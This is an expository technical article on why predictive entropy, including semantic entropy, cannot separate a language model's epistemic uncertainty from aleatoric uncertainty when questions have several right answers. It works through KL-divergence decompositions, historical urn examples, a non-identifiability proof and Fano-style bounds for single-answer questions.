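# Why predictive entropy cannot identify epistemic uncertainty when aleatoric uncertainty is present

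## Predictive entropy and the two kinds of uncertainty

A large language model answers a question by sampling words one after another from a probability distribution, so its answers to the same question can vary. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that uses this variation and other signals from the model to score how far to trust an answer. Predictive entropy, one of the most widely used scores, is low when the model concentrates its probability on one answer and high when it spreads it across many.

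A prediction can be divided between outcomes for two different reasons, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates with a coin and a word. Nobody can say in advance whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and studying the coin further doesn't help. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the outcomes themselves. A person who knows no Swahili, asked whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail", might also give each answer a 50 per cent chance, but that uncertainty is epistemic. It comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information can reduce it, in this case by looking the word up in a dictionary.

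*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to language models with two questions about diabetes. The first is which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, and the only right answer is insulin. The second is which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, and metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible answers, though not equally likely. A model that divides its probability among three hormones has epistemic uncertainty, but one that divides it among the three drugs may have very little. Tomov and colleagues prove that once questions can have several right answers, no calculation on the model's prediction alone, including entropy, can measure its epistemic uncertainty.

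### Entropy, divergence and the triangle

Two distributions describe each question. The predictive distribution, p, holds the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. The true answer distribution, p\*, holds the probabilities with which the answers really occur, or count as right. For the hormone question p\* puts probability 1 on insulin. For the drug question, suppose that p\* gives 0.5 to metformin, 0.3 to sulfonylureas and 0.2 to DPP-4 inhibitors, while the model's p gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. (The numbers are invented. What p\* ought to mean for a drug is itself open to argument: it could be the share of prescriptions, or the share of statements in medical texts. Tomov and colleagues estimate it from text.)

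Entropy is the average surprise in a distribution. The surprise of an answer with probability p is −log p, so a likely answer carries little of it and a rare one a lot. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the model's prediction,

H(p) = −Σ p log p = 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.80.

The same sum for p\* is about 1.03. With three answers, the maximum is log 3, or about 1.10, reached when each has probability one third. The minimum is 0, when one answer has all the probability.

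The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions:

KL(p\*‖p) = Σ p\* log(p\*/p) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.09.

Individual terms in the sum can be negative, as the metformin term is here, but the total never is. It equals zero only when the prediction matches the truth exactly. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them in this example changes it from 0.092 to 0.085. It is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer with nonzero true probability.

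With three possible answers, every distribution corresponds to a point in a triangle. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) defines the general form of this shape, the probability simplex, as the set of all lists of K non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Each corner stands for certainty about one answer. A point on an edge rules out the answer at the opposite corner, and the centre gives all three an equal chance. Entropy is zero at the corners and highest at the centre. The true distribution for the hormone question is at the insulin corner. The one for the drug question is somewhere in the interior, and the model's output doesn't determine where. Entropy can be computed from one point in the triangle, but a divergence requires two, and sampling answers from a model gives information about only one of them, p.

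### Splitting the total

Entropy and divergence fit together through a third quantity, the cross-entropy. It is the average surprise of a model when the answers really come from p\*:

CE(p\*, p) = −Σ p\* log p.

Since log p equals log p\* minus log(p\*/p), the sum separates into two parts:

CE(p\*, p) = −Σ p\* log p\* + Σ p\* log(p\*/p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p).

Tomov and colleagues take the left-hand side as total uncertainty, H(p\*) as aleatoric uncertainty and KL(p\*‖p) as epistemic uncertainty. In the drug example the total is 1.12, of which 1.03 is aleatoric and 0.09 epistemic. Even a perfect model would have an average surprise of 1.03, because the answers really do vary. The divergence is the extra surprise caused by errors in the model's probabilities. For the hormone question H(p\*) is zero, so all of the total is epistemic.

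Calling the divergence "epistemic" implies that learning could remove it. As Tomov and colleagues state in a footnote, this assumes that the model class, meaning every distribution that a given kind of model could produce under some setting of its parameters, is rich enough to represent p\*. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide the gap between a trained model and the truth into the distance from the trained model to the best model in its class, which more data can shrink, and the distance from that best model to the truth, which remains when the class is not rich enough, even with more data of the same kind. They count both as epistemic because a better choice of model class could in principle close the second distance. The assumption that the class is rich enough seems mild for a large language model and a short factual question, but it would be a poor one for a small classifier with a rigid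 form.

Whether uncertainty is "irreducible" also depends on how the problem is set up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap when a model sees one measurement but separate cleanly when it sees two. Similarly, *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the question "Who won the championship in 2024?", which has many right answers until somebody names the sport. The type 2 diabetes question is different, as Tomov and colleagues read it, because a clear request for one suitable drug still has several right answers. In both cases, p\* has positive entropy for the question as worded, so the decomposition applies to both.

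Schweighofer and colleagues put the two distributions in the opposite order, so their total is H(p) + KL(p‖p\*). Under that convention, the predictive entropy is the aleatoric uncertainty, treated as a property of the model that makes the prediction, so the question of whether it measures epistemic uncertainty does not arise in the same form.

### From free text to a set of answers

All of this assumes a short list of possible answers, but a language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, and "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings. Entropy over strings therefore mixes uncertainty about the answer with variation in wording.

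*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to exclude variation in wording from the entropy. The method samples several answers to the same question from a single model, then groups them by meaning. A smaller language model judges whether one answer entails, or logically implies, another. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other when read together with the question, which is included because a bare answer such as "Paris" entails nothing on its own. Sameness of meaning is transitive, so the method needs to compare a new answer with only one member of each existing group. It then adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups.

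In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. If the second answer had been "Rome", there would have been nothing to merge and the entropy would have stayed at 0.94.

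Some commercial models do not provide the probabilities of their outputs. For these models, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, propose a discrete version that only counts answers, which they found performs about as well as the version with probabilities. If seven of ten samples recommend metformin, two a sulfonylurea and one a DPP-4 inhibitor, the estimate of p is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the discrete semantic entropy is the 0.80 computed above.

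The grouping is good but not exact. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found the entailment check right in 92.7 per cent of cases on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5 per cent on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports pairwise agreement with a human rater of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for methods of this type. Context causes some of the errors. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of a television service where the check put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into separate groups, which gave a high entropy for what was probably one answer. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues point out in *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) that all-or-nothing groups also ignore degrees of similarity, so "apple" is as far from "granny smith" as from "house".

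Estimating the divergence from samples adds a difficulty, because a finite sample can miss a right answer altogether. Tomov and colleagues draw 30 answers per question and assign a floor probability of 0.01 to any right answer that does not appear. One of their examples is the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs. The true distribution is 0.30 for heat, 0.34 for fuel and 0.36 for oxygen, but the model's sampled answers are 0.4 heat, 0.4 oxygen and 0.2 carbon, with no fuel. The divergence is about 1.1, and the missing fuel accounts for all of it. A floor of 0.001 would have raised it to about 1.9. The measured size of epistemic uncertainty can therefore depend a good deal on the choice of floor, even when the model has clearly left something out.

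Grouping answers by meaning only accounts for paraphrase. Metformin and sulfonylureas mean different things, so they correctly stay in different groups, and the entropy over the groups is still the entropy of p. Farquhar and colleagues write that they do not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Nikitin and colleagues do not try to separate them either, reasoning that both contribute to a model's errors.

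A second, Bayesian definition of epistemic uncertainty measures the disagreement (the mutual information) among the models that remain plausible given the training data, and it does not require p\*. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) observes that, under this definition, the semantic entropy of a single model is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty.

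### Why the difference matters in practice

The source of a system's uncertainty may not matter if the system must always give one answer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often argue this way. The argument no longer applies when the system has other options, such as declining to answer or looking something up, because the best option then depends on the source of the uncertainty.

If the model lacks knowledge, it can abstain, search, or say that it is unsure, and its developers can train it on more data. If the question is unclear, the model should ask what the user meant. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda et al., 2026) adds a case in which no special action is needed. A model asked for an animal that lives in the desert can name any of dozens with full confidence, but its entropy will be high because its probability is divided among them. A system that abstained whenever entropy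 was high would refuse this question, even though it would almost certainly answer correctly. If the user would benefit from the full range of answers, as with the diabetes drugs, the model can list them instead.

The same confusion affects error prediction. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) uses an example from AmbigQA, a set of real search queries that annotators have marked for ambiguity. The question is what you call it when you mix up the letters of a word, and both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are valid answers. If a model splits its probability between the two, its entropy is high, and the usual method would flag a probable mistake.

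Treating one kind of uncertainty as the other wastes effort, and *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much. Baan and colleagues gave six models AmbigQA questions, first as written and then reworded by annotators to leave one reading, and scored the answers against a single intended meaning. The rewording raised the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash from 59.1 to 68.7 per cent, but that of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, only from 33.1 to 33.7 per cent. Baan and colleagues' explanation, which is likely right, is that the smaller model lacked the facts, so a clearer question helped it little. By default, the six models rarely asked for clarification or abstained. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports the same pattern in other models, including some that correctly labelled a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it.

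Some researchers doubt that two categories of uncertainty are enough for conversation. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Kirchhof and colleagues that the classical definitions "contradict each other and lose their meaning" in open-ended, interactive tasks, where a follow-up question can resolve ambiguity that looked irreducible. This is a fair objection to attaching fixed labels to a whole dialogue, but it is weaker against the definitions above, which concern one question in one wording, with its own p\*.

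Ambiguity is common in question-answering datasets. More than half of the natural queries used to build AmbigQA were ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used labels from a language model to estimate that about 16 per cent of questions are ambiguous even in TriviaQA, which researchers commonly use as a test with one right answer per question.

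## Why one prediction fits both full knowledge and ignorance

A probability does not show how much evidence supports it. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce illustrated this in *The Probability of Induction* (1878) with a bean taken at random from a large bag and hidden under a thimble. To judge its colour, we draw other beans one at a time, putting each back and mixing the bag before the next draw. After one white bean and one black, an even chance that the hidden bean is black looks about right. After a thousand draws, about half of them white, the chance still looks even, but we have far better grounds for saying so and could plan a long series of bets around it. Peirce concludes that stating a belief properly takes two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it. When we know very little, he adds, the second may matter more than the first.

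He also objected to writing complete ignorance as an even chance. Suppose we know nothing about the hair colour of the inhabitants of Saturn. The rule gives a chance of one half that their colour lies in any region we mark on a colour chart. It therefore gives one half to each of two regions that don't overlap, and only one half to a larger region that contains both, even though the two smaller chances already add up to 1. The rule's answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Entropy has a similar weakness. Two language models with no information about which hormone is the right answer might spread their probability evenly, one over three hormones and the other over thirty. Their entropies would be 1.10 and 3.40.

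### Two urns with the same odds

The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, called the second number the weight of the argument. Relevant new evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes compares two urns. One contains black and white balls in equal proportions. The other contains them in unknown proportions, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but the argument for that figure has more weight in the first.

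More evidence usually narrows a belief, but Keynes shows that it can also widen one, so narrowness is not a reliable measure of weight. Suppose that a quantity might be any whole number from 5 to 9, with 5 the most probable, and that further evidence leaves only 5, 8 and 9. We then know more, but the remaining possibilities can be more spread out around 5.

The same thing can happen to a language model's entropy. In the earlier example about diabetes drugs, the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with metformin first. A model trained on text about little except metformin might predict 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, with an entropy of 0.11. After further training it predicts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and its entropy rises to 0.80 even though its epistemic uncertainty falls from 1.28 to 0.09. Someone who used entropy to measure ignorance would wrongly conclude that the training had made the model worse.

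Keynes was unsure whether the weight of evidence had much practical importance. He found it plausible that a decision should take account of it, but struggled to think of a clear example. He also saw no principle for deciding when to stop collecting evidence and act. He still asked whether we ought to prefer acting on the probability that rests on more knowledge when two probabilities are equal (Chew, Miao and Zhong, 2023).

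Forty years later, Daniel Ellsberg posed a similar choice as a bet in *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Urn I contains 100 red and black balls in a ratio the player does not know. Urn II contains 50 of each. The player names a colour, draws a ball and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but most preferred Urn II to Urn I both for a bet on red and for a bet on black.

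No probabilities for Urn I can explain both preferences. If a player prefers Urn II for red because red is more probable there, the probability of red in Urn I must be below one half. By the same reasoning, so must the probability of black. But every ball is red or black, so the two probabilities must add up to 1.

In a second example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People often preferred betting on red to betting on black, but preferred betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Someone asked for a single prediction might well give each colour a probability of one third. The probability for red comes from a count of the balls, while the other two are guesses, but a reader can't tell this from three equal numbers.

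Ellsberg collected these answers informally, so they are weak evidence about how common the preferences are. When he pointed out the conflict, some people changed their minds, but a number of thoughtful people decided to keep their original choices, including L. J. Savage, the statistician whose axioms of rational choice the preferences violate. Showing people two balls from Urn I beforehand, one red and one black, did not change the pattern much.

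Ellsberg's explanation is that people respond to the quality of their information about the odds, as well as to the prize and the probability of winning it. He called this "ambiguity". (In question answering, an ambiguous question is instead one with several right answers. Urn II is unambiguous in Ellsberg's sense because its odds are exactly known, even though either colour can come up.) He argues that the probabilities of the colours cannot express a judgement about the quality of the information, because they already include any evidence about the colours. The judgement has to be recorded separately, much as Peirce had concluded.

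The economist Frank Knight imagined a similar comparison between two urns, and he thought that a person who did not know the mixture would have to act as though the chances were equal. That is reasonable for a single bet, but the difference in knowledge affects the prediction for a second draw. Keynes notes that drawing a white ball from an urn of unknown proportions and putting it back makes white more probable on the next draw. If all 101 possible mixtures in Urn I are equally likely, drawing a red ball and putting it back raises the probability of red on the next draw from 0.50 to 0.67. In Urn II, the probability stays at 0.50. Because the predictions for the two urns differ after one observation, pairs of answers can carry information that a single prediction lacks.

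### The same problem in machine learning

A Bayesian model predicts a coin toss from a distribution over α, the coin's probability of landing heads. Its predicted probability of heads is the average of α under that distribution. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a distribution in which every value of α from 0 to 1 is equally probable with one in which α is certainly one half. The average is one half in both cases, so the prediction is the same whether nothing is known about the coin's bias or the coin is known to be fair. They describe the epistemic uncertainty as "averaged out".

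The problem also arises when the odds are uneven. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the example of a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, or very uncertain about an estimate of 20 per cent. The 20 per cent forecast has lower entropy, even though it is based on less knowledge.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) compares more beliefs of this kind. In the first, all biases are equally probable. In the second, the probability is concentrated near one half. In the third, the coin is equally likely to be one that always lands heads or one that always lands tails. All three average to one half, so their predictions have the maximum entropy for two outcomes, 0.69 nats. If the belief is instead spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85, the entropy falls to 0.65 because the average has moved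 away from one half. Wimmer and colleagues find this strange, since a person who has narrowed the coin down to two possibilities arguably knows more than one who can only place its bias somewhere in that interval. They accept that the measure could be defended because the next toss is equally hard to predict under each of the three beliefs that average to one half. This is a fair defence of entropy as a measure of how predictable an outcome is, but not as a measure of how much the model has learned about the coin.

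Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace the difficulty to the rule that probabilities add up to 1. When a detective adds a name to a list of suspects, the detective knows less about who did it, but no other suspect becomes less plausible. A probability distribution cannot represent this change, because raising the probability of one answer lowers the total probability of the others by the same amount. The distribution can only become flatter or more peaked, and entropy measures how flat it is.

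Keeping the whole belief about α, instead of only its average, supplies Peirce's second number, since a narrow belief and a wide one with the same average can now be told apart. But Wimmer and colleagues point out that the original problem can recur in the distribution over biases. The same even distribution could represent complete ignorance or exact knowledge that a factory makes coins with every bias in equal numbers (the factory is an added illustration).

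Weight also differs from the KL divergence, because weight measures the evidence for a prediction and the divergence measures the prediction's distance from the truth. Somebody who knows nothing about the mixture in Urn I might give each colour a probability of 0.5. The divergence is then 0.69 if all 100 balls are red, 0.08 if 70 are, and about 0.20 on average over the 101 possible mixtures. If 50 are red it is zero, although the person is still guessing. When epistemic uncertainty is defined as KL(p\*‖p), a guess that happens to be right therefore has zero epistemic uncertainty. That is acceptable for judging a model's answers, because a user can act safely on probabilities that are right by luck. But "the model's lack of knowledge" is then shorthand for the error in its probabilities, and the proof that follows is about that error.

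### The non-identifiability proof

A quantity is non-identifiable if different values of it fit the available information equally well. Tomov and colleagues prove that epistemic uncertainty is non-identifiable when the only information is the model's prediction.

Their proposition applies to any question with K possible answers, where K is at least 2. Take any prediction p over those answers and any function f that turns a prediction into a number. Then there are two possible true distributions, p₁\* and p₂\*, such that

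KL(p₁\*‖p) = 0 and KL(p₂\*‖p) ≥ log K.

The first truth is the prediction itself. If p₁\* = p, the divergence is zero and the model has no epistemic uncertainty.

The second truth puts probability 1 on the answer that the model considers least likely. Call that answer's predicted probability p_min. Only one term of the divergence remains:

KL(p₂\*‖p) = 1 × log(1/p_min) = −log p_min.

The K predicted probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/K, which makes −log p_min at least log K. The prediction is the same under both truths, so f(p) is also the same. It cannot equal zero and also equal log K or more, which completes the proof.

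A model might give three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the answers really occur in those proportions, the predictive entropy of 0.90 is entirely aleatoric. If only the third answer is right, the aleatoric uncertainty is zero and the epistemic uncertainty is 2.30. A sample of answers from the model would look the same in both cases.

The true distribution need not be at one of these extremes. Mix the two truths by giving weight t to the least likely answer and weight 1 − t to the prediction:

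p\*(t) = (1 − t) p + t p₂\*.

If p_min is greater than zero, the divergence changes continuously from 0 to −log p_min as t increases from 0 to 1, so every value in between is the epistemic uncertainty for some true distribution. For the prediction of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, setting t to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 gives divergences of 0.19, 0.63 and 1.28.

No truth can produce a larger value than −log p_min. This follows from the decomposition of the cross-entropy, which can be rearranged as

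KL(p\*‖p) = CE(p\*, p) − H(p\*).

The cross-entropy is an average of surprises, so it cannot exceed the largest surprise, −log p_min. Subtracting the entropy of the truth cannot increase it, because entropy is never negative. The possible values of the difference therefore fill the whole interval from 0 to −log p_min.

The table gives the interval for three predictions over three answers.

| Prediction p | Entropy H(p) | Lowest possible epistemic uncertainty | Highest possible epistemic uncertainty |
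|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 | 4.61 |

The most confident prediction allows the widest range of epistemic uncertainty. A model that gives each of three answers a probability of one third is never badly wrong, whichever is right. A model that gives two of the answers 0.01 each would be badly wrong if one of those two were the only correct answer. If it gave them zero, the highest possible epistemic uncertainty would be infinite. Tomov and colleagues reason that this should not happen with a language model, which in principle gives every possible string some probability.

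The width of the interval also limits how accurate any estimate can be. Someone who sees only p can minimize the largest possible error by guessing the middle of the interval. For the three predictions in the table, that guess could still be wrong by up to 0.55, 1.15 and 2.30.

The uniform prediction determines the total uncertainty, but not how much of it is aleatoric and how much is epistemic. Every answer has the same surprise, log 3, so the cross-entropy, which is the sum of the two, is 1.10 whatever the truth is. For the other two predictions, even the total is unknown. With 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it can be anywhere from 0.51, if only the first answer is right, to 2.30, if only the third is. The total equals the prediction's entropy, 0.90, if the model is exactly right, but may differ from it otherwise.

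Even if we know how much aleatoric uncertainty a question has, subtracting it from the entropy doesn't generally give the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the prediction is again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the true probabilities are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The two distributions contain the same three numbers, so their entropies are equal and the subtraction gives zero. But the epistemic uncertainty is 0.76, because the model has assigned the probabilities to the wrong answers.

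However, information about the true probabilities can shorten the interval. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, the player knows that the true probability of red is one third. This lowers the highest possible divergence for a uniform prediction from 1.10 to 0.46, which occurs when the other 60 balls are all the same colour. The player learns the probability of red from the description of the urn, and nobody could have inferred it from the three equal predicted probabilities.

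### Which scores the proof covers

The proof does not depend on the formula for f, so f can be any function whose only input is the list of probabilities. It could be entropy, the probability of the top answer, or the gap between the top two probabilities. It could also be a neural network trained to predict epistemic uncertainty from the list. However large the network is and however much training data it had, it must give the same score to any two questions that produce the same list.

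The proof also applies to semantic entropy. It groups answers by meaning before calculating entropy, but the result of the grouping is still one predictive distribution. The true distribution could equal that prediction, or it could put all its probability on the answer with the lowest predicted probability.

Drawing more samples doesn't help either, because it only improves our estimate of p, and the proof already treats p as known exactly. Repeated draws from an urn reveal its mixture because the balls come from the urn whose contents we want to know. A model's answers come from the model, so with more separate samples we can estimate its probabilities more precisely, but we learn nothing about whether those probabilities are right.

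Some common scores are harder to classify because they use the text of the answers as well as a list of numbers. Tomov and colleagues study one called SAR ("shifting attention to relevance"), which compares the meanings of sampled answers and gives more weight to the words that matter most. They extend their conclusion to such methods because measures of variation in the answers tend to correlate with entropy. This argument is reasonable but weaker than the proof. The words "insulin", "cortisol" and "dopamine" could in principle help a reader guess what kind of question produced them, and the proposition would not apply to a score that used this clue.

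The KL divergence is not essential to the proposition. Any measure of error that is zero when the prediction equals the truth and positive otherwise leads to the same conflict between two possible truths. For example, the sum of squared differences between the true and predicted probabilities can reach at most 0.67, 1.26 and 1.94 for the three predictions in the table. These values are smaller than the divergences and stay finite even if the model gives an answer zero probability, but the most confident prediction again has the widest range.

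### Worst cases and averages

The proof shows that certain true distributions p\* are possible, but not that they are common. Developers train models to bring p close to p\*, so a good model will rarely give 0.01 to the only right answer. Tomov and colleagues conclude that a score based on p cannot reliably separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and they are right about any single question for which nothing else is known. Their conclusion doesn't establish how often the score misleads over a large set of questions.

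Two invented sets of questions show how far the average can be from the worst case. Each question has three possible answers, and the model assigns them probabilities of either 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 (a confident prediction) or one third each (an even prediction). In the first set, every question has one right answer, and every confident prediction puts 0.98 on it. The epistemic uncertainty is then 0.02 for confident predictions and 1.10 for even ones, so in any pair with one of each, the question with the higher entropy also has the higher epistemic uncertainty.

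In the second set, all three answers to every question are equally right, so the even predictions now have no epistemic uncertainty and the confident ones have 1.98. The model's predictions and their entropies are the same in both sets. The proposition also holds in both, but entropy ranks the questions by epistemic uncertainty perfectly in the first set and exactly backwards in the second. Whether a score works on average depends on which true answer distributions tend to occur with which predictions, and the score's formula doesn't include that information.

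Real models can fall between these extremes. Tomov and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 models on MAQA\*, a set of questions with several right answers for which they had estimated the true distributions. They measured how often a score puts two questions in the order of their true epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.69 for the smallest model (one billion parameters) but only 0.52 for the largest (27 billion). According to them, the small model often did not know any right answer and produced arbitrary ones, so its entropy was high where its error was high. The small model's correlation is consistent with the proof, but a developer who relied on it would have lost nearly all of it by moving to the larger, better model.

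Whether the worst case or the average matters more depends on the use. A company that wants to send the least reliable tenth of its model's answers to a human reviewer can use a score that is right more often than not, as long as the company checks the score on questions like those its users ask. The average is less useful for judging one answer about one patient. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make this point about medical tests, where a patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her own case and can't learn that from the test's average reliability.

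Absurd answers can widen the proposition's interval, because a language model can give a tiny probability to almost any string. If the least likely answer has a probability of one in a million, the top of the interval is 13.8, but that value applies only if the absurd answer is the only right one, which nobody should worry much about. It is reasonable to leave absurd answers out of the list, and doing so removes the most extreme values. The problem remains, though, because the table has only three answers, and all three could be plausible.

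Other kinds of information fall outside the proof altogether:

- **The text of the question.** A reader who sees that a question asks which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks can tell that it has one right answer, whatever the model predicts. A score that takes both the question and p as input can therefore treat two identical predictions differently.
- **The model's hidden states,** which are the numbers it computes internally before it produces an answer. Two questions could lead to the same p through different hidden states. Tomov and colleagues tested scores built from hidden states and found that they also did poorly on ambiguous questions, but they say plainly that this is an experimental finding with no proof behind it.
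- **Several answers that depend on one another.** If a model sees one answer to a question before it predicts another, the change in its prediction can reveal something that the first prediction did not, as the second draw did with the urns.

The proof doesn't rule out these approaches, but none of them is guaranteed to work. A hidden state might contain no usable information about the model's epistemic uncertainty, and a model might misinterpret a question's wording as easily as it gets a fact wrong.

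The proof also assumes that the question may have more than one right answer. It considers two possible true distributions p\*. The one with high epistemic uncertainty has a single right answer. The one with zero epistemic uncertainty is the prediction p itself, so it has several right answers whenever the model spreads its probability over several. If we know in advance that the question has only one right answer, then p\* = p is impossible unless the prediction is completely certain, and for any other prediction the lowest possible epistemic uncertainty is above zero.

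## What entropy guarantees when each question has one right answer

When a question has one right answer, the true distribution p\* is at a corner of the triangle and the aleatoric uncertainty is zero. As in the non-identifiability proof, the divergence then reduces to a single term:

KL(p\*‖p) = −log p(right answer).

The epistemic uncertainty is the surprise of the right answer, which is the negative natural log of the probability the model gives it. On the hormone question, a model that gives insulin a probability of 0.9 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.11, and a model that gives it 0.1 has 2.30.

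Knowing that a question has one right answer narrows the possible values of epistemic uncertainty but doesn't determine which is correct. For the earlier prediction of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, epistemic uncertainty can be anything from 0 to 2.30 if the question might be ambiguous. If it has one right answer, only three values are possible: 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30. The prediction and its entropy of 0.90 are the same whichever answer is right, so we still can't identify epistemic uncertainty from them. The smallest possible value is the surprise of the model's top answer, −log p_max, which anyone who has the whole prediction can calculate.

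Tomov and colleagues prove two theorems about what follows from entropy alone. The first is that high entropy guarantees a minimum amount of epistemic uncertainty. The second is that low entropy makes low epistemic uncertainty likely, provided the model does well enough on average.

### High entropy

Suppose a question has K possible answers, one of them right, and the entropy of the prediction is at least δ. Let α be the highest probability that any answer can have in such a prediction. Then the epistemic uncertainty is at least −log α, by the first theorem.

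To find α, fix the top probability at some value a and ask how high the entropy can go. We can calculate entropy in two stages, first for whether the answer is the top one, and then for which of the others it is if it isn't:

H(p) = h(a) + (1 − a) H(rest).

Here h(a) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, and H(rest) is the entropy of the other K − 1 answers after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. H(rest) cannot exceed log(K − 1), its value when those answers are equally likely. Therefore

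H(p) ≤ −a log a − (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(K − 1)).

The right-hand side falls steadily from log K to 0 as a rises from 1/K to 1. A prediction with an entropy of at least δ therefore cannot have a top probability above the point where the right-hand side equals δ, and that point is α:

−α log α − (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(K − 1)) = δ.

The right answer cannot be more probable than the top answer, so its probability is at most α and its surprise is at least −log α, which completes the proof.

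With three answers and an entropy of 0.95, the solution is α = 0.6, since 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 1.61 ≈ 0.95. The epistemic uncertainty is then at least 0.51, and a prediction of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 reaches this minimum if the first answer is right. A prediction of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.90, which gives α = 0.64 and a minimum of 0.44. This is slightly lower than the 0.51 we get directly from the top probability, because some predictions with the same entropy have a higher top probability.

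Robert Fano proposed the inequality behind this proof in 1952 and formally published it in 1961, according to *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012). *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) derives it as a special case of a result for a wider family of entropies, and shows that the two sides are equal only if all answers except the most likely one are equally likely.

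Fano's inequality comes from communication theory, where a receiver has to work out which of several messages came through a noisy channel. The sender sent only one message, so there is one right answer. The probabilities in that setting are also the real chances of each message given the signal, so 1 − p_max is the receiver's actual chance of error. A language model's probabilities need not be accurate in this way. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.6 on every question would never be wrong if it always chose its top answer, yet its epistemic uncertainty would be 0.51 every time. High entropy on an unambiguous question therefore shows that the model has put some probability on wrong answers, but not that its top answer is wrong.

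The theorem also requires answers to be grouped correctly. In the earlier television service example, the entailment check put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into separate groups. If a model split its probability equally between these two wordings, the entropy over the groups would be 0.69, and the equation with K = 2 would give a minimum epistemic uncertainty of 0.69. The true epistemic uncertainty would be zero, because all the probability is on the right answer.

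### More possible answers, a weaker bound

The number of possible answers, K, matters a good deal in the equation for α. In the table, the entropy stays at 0.95 and only K changes.

| Possible answers K | Highest top probability α | Minimum epistemic uncertainty |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

With 30 answers, a model can put 0.85 on one of them and about 0.005 on each of the other 29. Those 29 answers contribute most of the entropy, even though their total probability is only 0.15. The equation for α implies that (1 − α) log(K − 1) cannot exceed δ, so 1 − α is at most δ/log(K − 1). For a fixed entropy, α therefore tends to 1 and the minimum tends to zero as K grows. The decline is slow because it depends on the logarithm of K.

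Entropy can therefore rank two questions in the wrong order even if neither is ambiguous. Suppose a model gives 0.6 and 0.4 to the two answers to a yes-or-no question, and makes the 30-answer prediction just described for another question. The entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. If the top answer is right both times, the epistemic uncertainties are 0.51 and 0.17, so the question with the higher entropy has the lower epistemic uncertainty.

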